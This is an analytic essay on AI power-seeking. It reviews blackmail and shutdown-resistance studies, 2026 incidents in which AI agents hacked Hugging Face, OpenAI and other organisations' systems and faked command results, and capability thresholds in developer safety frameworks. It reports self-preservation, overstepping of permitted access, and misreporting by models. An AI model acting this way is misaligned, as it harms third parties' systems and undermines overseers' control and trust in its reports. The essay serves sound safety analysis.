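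In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models from several developers by putting them in charge of email at fictional companies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts the best-known case, in which a Claude 4 model learned from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

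Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of the main version of the experiment, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In that version, the company was both replacing the model and abandoning the goal it had given the model. Lynch and colleagues then changed these conditions one at a time. Some models did harmful things when only the threat of replacement or only the conflict over goals was present, but almost none did when both were absent. Because the models stayed the same throughout, this is good evidence that the situation and the assigned goal triggered the behaviour.

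The blackmail study is much weaker evidence about skill than about motive and awareness. Blackmail by email takes a little planning and an understanding of why the supervisor would want to keep his affair secret, but no ability that an ordinary office worker lacks. The study shows that a model can have the motive and awareness even if it would have had very little chance of getting away with blackmail in reality.

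Some models also resorted to blackmail when the researchers told them the replacement would pursue the same goal. Imitation of human motives explains this better than reasoning from the task does.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The model finds a threat, a secret and a deadline in the same small set of emails, which makes it easy to guess what is supposed to happen next. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that putting the clues so close together might have prompted the model's response, and they said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

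Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This makes simple role-play a less convincing explanation, since one might expect a model that was only playing a part to blackmail more when it took the scenario for fiction. It also raises the worry that tests understate how badly models would behave in real use. But the researchers did not control what the model believed. A model already inclined to behave well may also be more likely to question the scenario, in which case its suspicion wouldn't be the cause of its good behaviour.

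### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a much simpler test. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

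The more capable models resisted shutdown more often, but they also differed from the others in how their developers had trained them, so this pattern doesn't show that general capability was the cause. When the models were also instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. All three were among the strongest models of the time, so a difference that large must come mostly from something other than general capability, probably training.

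The main criticism is that the instructions conflicted, because the models had a job to finish and nothing suggested that shutdown was more important. Schlatter and colleagues responded by making the instruction clearer. They told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and it still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when they said that this instruction took priority over every other.

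Researchers at Google DeepMind ran further tests on three leading models. When they explained exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next task, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they explained that the model would be deleted and replaced by a more capable system. This result counts against the idea that the models were imitating people who are afraid to die, because the news of their deletion should have made them resist more. But in Palisade's own variations, resistance depended partly on how strongly the wording evoked self-preservation, which supports that idea. Perhaps models respond to both dramatic language and sensible reasons, and the prompt determines which has more influence.

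In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence about catastrophe. They come from one kind of task with little at stake, and once the instructions were clear, it was mostly Grok 4 that resisted shutdown. He is right about catastrophe, but the fact that the problem was mostly limited to one model is less reassuring, because a company had released that model to the public. Still, a system strongly determined to survive shouldn't go from resisting shutdown 67% of the time to 2% because of a more emphatic sentence. The results look more like a failure to prioritise instructions correctly, which could still be dangerous in a system that controlled something important.

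The two 2025 studies also ranked models differently. OpenAI's o3 was among the most resistant models in the shutdown test but ranked near the bottom in the blackmail study. It often misunderstood the original blackmail scenario, and in a version adapted for it, it resorted to blackmail in only 9% of runs. If power-seeking were a stable trait that grew with general intelligence, o3 should have ranked similarly in both studies.

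### Training for results and training for approval

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues, compares training methods directly. The researchers expected that models trained by reinforcement learning to get results, such as OpenAI's o1, would pursue instrumental goals more than models trained mainly to produce answers that people approve of. In one case, a model assigned to make money tried to copy itself without being asked.

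The hypothesis is plausible, because training for results rewards any behavior that produces them. But o1 was also better at reasoning than most models trained the older way, so if it pursued more instrumental goals, the cause could be either the training method or greater skill at finding useful intermediate steps. The comparison between A2C and Rainbow was less affected by this problem, since both algorithms started with no knowledge and learned on the same board. An equivalent experiment for language models would train two copies of one model by different methods and compare them when they solve equally many problems.

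Çağatan and Zhao come closer to this. They trained small language models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, directly on the rewards in several of the other gridworlds. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden safety score, and sometimes made it worse. The problem persisted in the larger models. This is evidence that training for results can produce unintended behaviour in models of varying ability, though the behaviour was mostly exploiting a badly chosen reward, which is not power-seeking.

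### Gemini 4 Argon

By late 2026, the models in these studies were well behind the frontier. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is far more capable than o3 or Grok 4, but agents running on it still tried to get into a real organisation's systems without permission, as IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reports. Trajectory Labs, a safety research company, had given the roughly 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to give up.

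The most sensible response to an impossible task is to report that it can't be done, but an order never to stop rules this out. The same agents might have behaved well without that order, or with a task they could finish. Only further runs could separate the effects of the order and the task, so the test doesn't show that general ability caused the behaviour.

Good behaviour in such a test would also be hard to interpret, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats test awareness and deliberate underperformance as things to check for when assessing the model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. The report also concludes that AI was not yet significantly accelerating AI research end to end, so even passing every test now would be little evidence of how a successor with much stronger research skills would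 behave.

### An experiment that would separate skill from breadth

None of these studies varied one skill relevant to gaining power while holding general ability fixed and measured whether the system sought power. The experiment on Cicero's messages comes closest, because it changed what Cicero could communicate and kept its strategy the same. But it measured success in a game in which every player's goal is to gain power. The studies of language models mostly compared different models, which vary in skill, breadth and training at once, or changed the situation around a single model.

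A better experiment would start with two models, one much broader than the other. The narrow one might learn only from computer code, technical manuals and records of network traffic, plus enough ordinary language to follow instructions. Researchers would make two copies of each model. They would train one copy of each on hacking until the two were equally good at it, and give the other copies the same amount of training on something irrelevant, such as chess. Then they would check that the hacking training had not changed the models' scores on other subjects.

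All four versions would get the same job and instructions in the same simulated company. The job shouldn't involve hacking. For example, the model might have to analyse sales records before a deadline, when extra computers would help but it has no permission to use them. Researchers would count attempts to take the computers separately from successes, since a better hacker will succeed more often once it tries. The table gives made-up attempt rates to show what each view predicts.

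| Version | If skill is what matters | If breadth is what matters | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, chess training | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Narrow, hacking training | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Broad, chess training | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Broad, hacking training | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With 500 runs of each version, the standard error on a rate of 20% would be about 1.8 percentage points, so differences this large would be easy to see. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two models trained in the same way can differ by chance, and more runs of the same model can't reveal that.

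A rise in attempts after hacking training could still have two causes. The model might already have had the motive and only lacked the skill, or the training might have taught it that breaking into systems is normal. To tell these apart, experimenters could leave a password for the extra computers in a file that all the models can read. Using the password would take no hacking skill, so if the hacking-trained models used it more often than the others, the training probably changed their inclinations as well as their abilities.

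The experiment should also vary awareness, because Carlsmith's argument requires it as well as skill and planning. Half of the narrow models could get a few pages explaining what the extra computers do, who controls them and what happens when a job misses its deadline. If the narrow models took the computers only after reading these pages, that would strongly support the view that a dangerous system needs to understand only its immediate surroundings. If they read the pages and still ignored the computers, while the broad hacker took them without any explanation, breadth would look much more important.

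Researchers should also do runs in which the extra computers are useless for the job. A model that takes them anyway isn't doing so to finish its work, and may be copying a pattern from its training or behaving at random. Researchers would also need to record how often each version identifies the task as a possible test, because the broad models are likely to do so more often, which could make them look safer than the narrow ones.

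Even a clear result would apply only to small-scale power-seeking, since a narrow model might easily take over a few computers but be unable to keep them once the staff noticed. The simulation would also have to be properly sealed off, since the experiment deliberately builds models that are good at hacking and gives them goals that more access would help them achieve.

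## Real break-ins by AI agents in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 were not experiments, so they had no control groups, and much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies whose models were responsible. But unlike tests in simulated offices, they involved real companies' computers and real login keys.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone without internet access, and gave some enough budget to run for days. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, so many agents were accidentally given an impossible task.

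One agent noticed that it could leave messages for other agents in the system that supplied them all with software, and it asked for help. METR, an evaluation group that investigated the incident with the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR says that within four hours they had a way to work out the flag for any task.

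The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But their instructions said that other approaches would fail, and they concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would check a record of each agent's actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

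The agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, with clues about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login keys exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day it found a way to read private files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in all, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been using the board for at least four hours.

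According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Many then stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of those agents noticed that their keys no longer worked and either reported this to the board or decided to wait.

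### What the agents were after

METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In overlapping categories, the model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or records of other runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

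The same analysis found a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login keys in 66 of the 100. This figure is the closest to instrumental convergence, since keys and servers are useful for almost any goal. METR adds that many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and just hoped to find something useful. One of the main coordinators, however, had hoped that Hugging Face's network might lead to the machines running the test. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it sent to look found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards.

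OpenAI's figures suggest that the situation contributed heavily to the agents' motive. In its version of the benchmark, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to end up on the board the longer they were allowed to work. The attempted break-in by agents running on Gemini 4 Argon also followed an impossible task.

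Training had made the attack more likely. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Agents probed forbidden infrastructure in this way more often as one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack went on. OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which probably helps explain why so many agents joined the attack.

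The agents' reasoning shows that they often knew they were out of bounds. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents had scruples. One refused to take part. Another, already using a hacked computer, asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would be social engineering. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

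The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain faked results from the agents' own commands, though the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they meant to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

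These findings come from a hurried investigation. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. The team did not have time to check the motive labels in detail, and it could not run its own tests on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. iTnews points out in *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* that OpenAI first said the agents were after the test's solutions. The later account, that they mostly wanted to disguise a cheat they already had, is better supported, but both describe an agent trying to pass a test.

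### Access that outlasted the agents

Some agents also attacked OpenAI's own computers. In one attempt, which began on 9 July, they tried to complete their task by replacing the program they had to break into with an easier one.

The 19 July break-ins went further. Agents in one run escaped from the software that confined them, took full control of the machine it ran on and moved on to other machines. In a separate run the same day, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the system that had hosted the message board. From there they took control of a group of OpenAI's cloud machines and obtained login tokens for services including the one that stored its secrets. OpenAI's technical report gives no motive for either run. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI account in which five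 agents built on others' work that day to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, so the aim was probably much the same as before.

Carlsmith thinks many jobs are too short for large-scale power-seeking to be worthwhile, and each of these agents had a short job. But the access one group gained was still available to the next group, which ran on a different model and had not helped to get it. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the company's models had created. Access can therefore build up across many short tasks even if no single agent plans for the long term.

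People could have stopped this sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI's staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were already using the shared software system as a message board. The staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. The agents' later success was partly due to that decision, not only to their skill.

### Claude and the other companies' models

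After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), it reported that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. According to TechSpot, the incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. That is about one run in 23,500, but we can't infer from it how often a model with a working internet connection would do the same, because most of the runs may not have had one.

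A fourth incident came to light in September. In all four, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone could have downloaded it.

Unlike in the Hugging Face case, Claude had been assigned to break in. Attacking a simulated company is a legitimate part of a hacking exercise, so the main question is whether Claude should have realised that the company was real. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence of this and pursued their tasks recklessly. It called the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says that this contradicts the explanation the company gave in July. Anthropic had already acknowledged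 in July that the response it most wanted, recognising a real target and stopping unprompted, was the exception. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes that passage, along with the company's warning against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain these actions. OpenAI says the institute told it that OpenAI models had also gone beyond the scope of a test that began on 25 July.

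Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Models from four developers were involved, so peculiarities in one company's training can't fully explain the break-ins.

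### Motive, awareness and ability in each case

| Case | What the access was for | What the system understood | What made it succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mainly clues about how the test was scored | What the keys and servers would open, and that this was out of bounds; it was wrong about the scorer | Hacking, cooperation among hundreds of agents, and keys that people had left exposed |
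| OpenAI, 19 July | Probably to get at the grading system | That the leftover keys would restore administrator access | Hacking, and reuse of earlier agents' work |
| The four Claude incidents | To complete a hacking exercise | How access would help with the exercise; it discounted signs that the target was real | Hacking, and an accidental internet connection |

The agents in these cases had a practical, local awareness of what an administrator can do, which is roughly what a company network calls for. Their wider understanding was often poor. They imagined a check that did not exist, and some thought, for reasons METR could not discover, that Hugging Face might host part of the test. These mistakes did not stop them from gaining access, but made that access of little use to them. It is therefore debatable whether the agents fully met Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness.

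None of the explanations needs consciousness, even though some agents wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" when they found the message board.

A drive to survive or dominate fits the evidence badly. Agents on the board repeatedly volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own task or end their run, so that the others could learn about the scorer. One still had a very large budget when the others urged it to finish early. It reasoned that its own chances were close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another tried to delay its experiment by two hours before it apparently agreed to go ahead. This is almost the opposite of the resistance that some models showed in laboratory shutdown tests. However, Bostrom had pointed out that software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, and a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for it may be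 harder to stop.

### Two readings of the incidents

On one reading, these break-ins are small examples of what Carlsmith and Omohundro warned about. A system with strong hacking skills and a narrow goal took access that nobody had given it, because the access looked useful. They had said that a goal this ordinary could lead to such behavior. On this reading, recent gains in hacking skill, especially in building exploits, suggest that later systems will get further with motives no worse than these.

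The other reading is that the agents were recklessly completing assigned tasks in badly built tests. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a version of this view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He describes the Hugging Face break-in as more a story about containment than about an attacker, and he thinks long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Constellation Research also reports the objection that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have hacked anyone without prompting.

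The objection about prompting is fair in Claude's case, because Claude was instructed to hack and got its understanding of the situation from Anthropic. It is weaker in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents had permission to attack only one program through one flaw, and they knew this didn't include a company's servers. Better containment would have prevented the damage, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were trying to do.

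The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that is recklessly trying to complete a task can have a motive to seek power in the sense used here. The second reading is right about the scale, since nothing in the published evidence suggests that any of these agents wanted lasting control over people. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

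After the incident, OpenAI ran something close to an experiment, measuring how often a model attacked out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product could cut this to less than 1% of the original rate. If this result holds up, general ability and hacking skill together were not enough to produce the behaviour, because a model with the same training mostly stopped when its setup changed. The new setup would not fully solve the problem, since a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the keys that the others used.

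### Why the cases can't isolate hacking skill

Every system in these incidents was a general-purpose model. The one behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Besides hacking, its agents read research papers, divided up work among hundreds of participants, pressed one another to keep promises and invented a way of signing messages after an accidental impersonation. Some concentrated on one part of the attack, but they were mostly copies of the same model, so they weren't specialists making up for one another's weaknesses. We can't tell from the transcripts which of these abilities the attack needed.

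The choice of tests also limits what we can learn. These were mostly hacking exercises with the usual safeguards turned off, so hacking was unsurprisingly the skill that brought results. They provide very little evidence about what a model would do if it were equally skilled at persuasion or military strategy.

The agents' breadth of ability may even have given them part of their motive for attacking Hugging Face. They already had the flags, but they kept going partly because they could read an academic paper and infer from it how a scorer might judge them. A narrower hacking program without that ability might have submitted its flag, passed the test and stopped. Or it might have learned the same thing from the warning in its instructions that other approaches would fail, and attacked Hugging Face anyway.

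## Expert judgement and official danger thresholds

No experiment has separated the effect of skill at particular tasks from the effect of broad ability, but governments and AI companies still have to decide which systems need extra precautions. The leading developers have mostly done this by naming particular skills, while the European Union's law starts with how broad a system's abilities are. These choices show what well-informed people think is worth guarding against. They are weaker evidence of what is dangerous, because a company may also choose a threshold that it knows how to test or can afford to meet.

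### Lists of dangerous capabilities

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, and more than 100 experts guided its second edition. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They think that for this to happen, the systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave them enough access to do so.

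Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities: planning and acting autonomously, deception, theory of mind (working out what people believe and want), situational awareness, evading oversight, persuasion, and making and adapting copies of itself. The list does not include general intelligence or consciousness, and they deliberately define the capabilities without assuming anything about consciousness. They add that experts disagree about "exactly what combination or level of capabilities" would be required.

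General intelligence is missing from this table, which supports the view that a few skills are enough, but less strongly than it seems to. The *International AI Safety Report* covers only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, so it didn't need to address whether a specialised system with the same seven abilities would be just as dangerous. Some of the abilities, such as predicting people's motives, also seem to need broad knowledge, as strategic awareness does.

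The report's description of current systems quickly became outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could not yet work autonomously long enough to cause a loss of control, and that researchers had seen the relevant abilities only in rudimentary forms in laboratories. The Hugging Face attack came five months later, but it doesn't affect their view of which abilities matter.

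Five of the seven entries closely match items on an earlier list of nine dangerous capabilities, from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane and colleagues (2023). The other four items on that list are hacking, political strategy, acquiring weapons and developing AI. The nine fit Carlsmith's conditions fairly well. Long-horizon planning is close to his agentic planning, and most of the others are skills that bring power. Situational awareness is a looser match for strategic awareness, because it mainly concerns a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, such as whether it is being tested. A model could know it is being tested and still have little idea what it would gain from money or computers.

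TakeOverBench is a website run by two campaigning organisations, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI. It tracks progress on the nine capabilities with public benchmarks and links these capabilities to four scenarios in which AI takes over. The table shows the scores it listed in April 2026.

| Capability | Benchmark | Best score listed | Months since last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CyBench | 55% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 6 |
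| Deception | None | None | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 13 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% (GPT-5) | 7 |
| Acquiring chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 13 |
| Acquiring biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR Horizon Benchmark | 12% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4 |
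| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% (an agent using Gemini 3 Pro) | 4 |
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 13 |

All of these models are well behind the frontier, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in December 2026. Some would be hard to interpret even if they were current. TakeOverBench uses a forecasting test to measure political strategy, but predicting an election is a different skill from winning one. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to trick another into saying a particular word, which is very different from persuading a general to change sides.

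The percentages also depend on where the site's makers set 100%. For long-horizon planning, 100% means completing half of the tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, so Claude Opus 4.5's score of 12% corresponds to tasks of about 4.8 hours. Until January 2026 the site used 8 hours instead of 40, and on that scale the same model would have scored 60%. Nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to manage before it could take over.

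TakeOverBench acknowledges that researchers have given takeover scenarios little serious academic attention, that the danger levels for individual capabilities are unknown, and that benchmarks can't always measure those capabilities reliably. The site is therefore useful as a record of which capabilities people worry about and how patchy the testing is, but it can't show how close a takeover is.

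### The case for watching skills instead of AGI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that policymakers should stop using AGI as a threshold, because people use the term in too many ways and AI systems don't acquire all human abilities at the same time. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the r's in "strawberry". An AI might threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car.

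One proposal is to base policy on three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. This is a convincing argument against using AGI as an alarm, since the alarm might go off too late or never. The argument holds even if abilities tend to rise together, as they do in language models, because a government can't tell from even a strong correlation when hacking ability has passed a particular level.

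But a good test for danger in general may not be a good test for power-seeking. Virology is on the list largely because terrorists could use an AI virologist to make a weapon, whatever the AI itself was trying to do. Hacking is relevant to both misuse and power-seeking. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about people attacking infrastructure with AI, and they also suggest limiting an AI's hacking ability to make it less likely to be able to copy itself off its developer's computers.

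AI research is on the list because Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI systems doing it could produce superintelligence. They keep that term because they consider it clearer and more useful than AGI. So they reject one measure of breadth as a threshold but still associate some of the greatest dangers with very broad ability.

### Which thresholds name a skill

Developers' safety frameworks specify which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of its policy as current on 2 December.

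| Developer | Thresholds for skills | Autonomy, reasoning or access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards, but only as research topics |
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons (two thresholds), automated research | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research | Instrumental reasoning good enough to undermine human control |

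None of the three uses general intelligence as a threshold, and none has a threshold for business or political strategy, which are both on Carlsmith's list. They differ on persuasion. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its framework, through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

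OpenAI's treatment of autonomy shows that thresholds are an imperfect guide to what a company fears. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to trigger fixed safeguards. Long-range autonomy and self-replication did not meet all five, and OpenAI was still working out how they might cause harm and how to test for them. A capability can therefore be missing from the main list because people understand it poorly, even if they think it could be very dangerous.

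### Hacking as a trigger

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that hacking is the only category in the framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Biology and chemistry trigger protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI's treatment of hacking is probably the closest any of these companies has come to adopting the view that one skill can make a misaligned AI dangerous.

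The framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in hacking. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Both routes require autonomy as well as skill, so a model that was excellent at finding flaws but needed a person to direct every step would not qualify.

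On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for signs of misalignment. Astra was a general-purpose model, but OpenAI took these steps because of the model's results in coding and hacking, not because it had passed a test of how broad its abilities were.

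GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack, was only at the High level, so a model can take access that nobody gave it without reaching the Critical level. OpenAI's framework is about severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack did far less harm than that, so it doesn't show that OpenAI set the Critical level too high.

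Anthropic based a decision even more clearly on one skill. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. The July version of Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for hacking, and its changelog lists no removal of one after April, so the policy apparently had no such threshold when Anthropic restricted the model.

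Anthropic was selling other general-purpose models to the public at the time, so breadth alone can't explain its decision not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. The decision is weaker evidence about power-seeking than about misuse, which doesn't require a model to act on its own. Mythos Preview was also a general-purpose model, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a system that could only hack.

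### Access, autonomy and automated research

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings deals more directly with AI acting against people. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic worries that such a system could carry out sabotage that permanently raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. It thinks that in the near term the threshold applies mainly to AI used inside AI companies. That AI might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

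This threshold differs from Carlsmith's conditions because the system doesn't have to outperform the best humans at anything. Moderate ability is enough if people trust the system enough and give it enough access. In that respect, the threshold is closer to Luuk's emphasis on control. Google DeepMind's threshold for instrumental reasoning concerns whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control.

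Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three separate arguments about misalignment risk: the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities, severe misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the damage. A narrow system could be safer or more dangerous than a general one on any of these counts. For example, a specialist hacking system might be excellent at covert action but have no access to a successor's training.

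Automated research is harder to classify as either a narrow skill or general intelligence. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Their work includes programming, designing experiments, judging results and deciding what to try next, so a system that could replace them would need fairly broad abilities, even if it were very bad at cooking or law.

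The threshold can also be met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the usual rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, on a trend likely to lead to even more acceleration. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A set of fairly narrow tools for coding and running experiments might produce this acceleration even if none of them could replace a researcher.

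Anthropic singled out AI research partly because faster progress in it could cause all the other dangerous capabilities to develop very quickly. This resembles Bostrom's argument that a few skills could be used to gain others. A company can therefore worry about a narrow skill mainly because it might lead to a broad range of other capabilities.

The threshold has been difficult to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of it was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the newer threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The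 two statements are compatible because the assessment was about a single model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading.

METR had already examined Anthropic's private data on earlier models. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times the usual rate, just below a doubling, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Crossing the threshold is therefore best understood as an early warning, since it doesn't show that a system is dangerous, let alone that it seeks power.

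### A law that starts from breadth

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the EU's strictest duties for model developers depend first on generality rather than a list of skills. They apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

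The second step is about how powerful the model is. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. For a typical language model, a rough estimate is

training operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion would put it just over. The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

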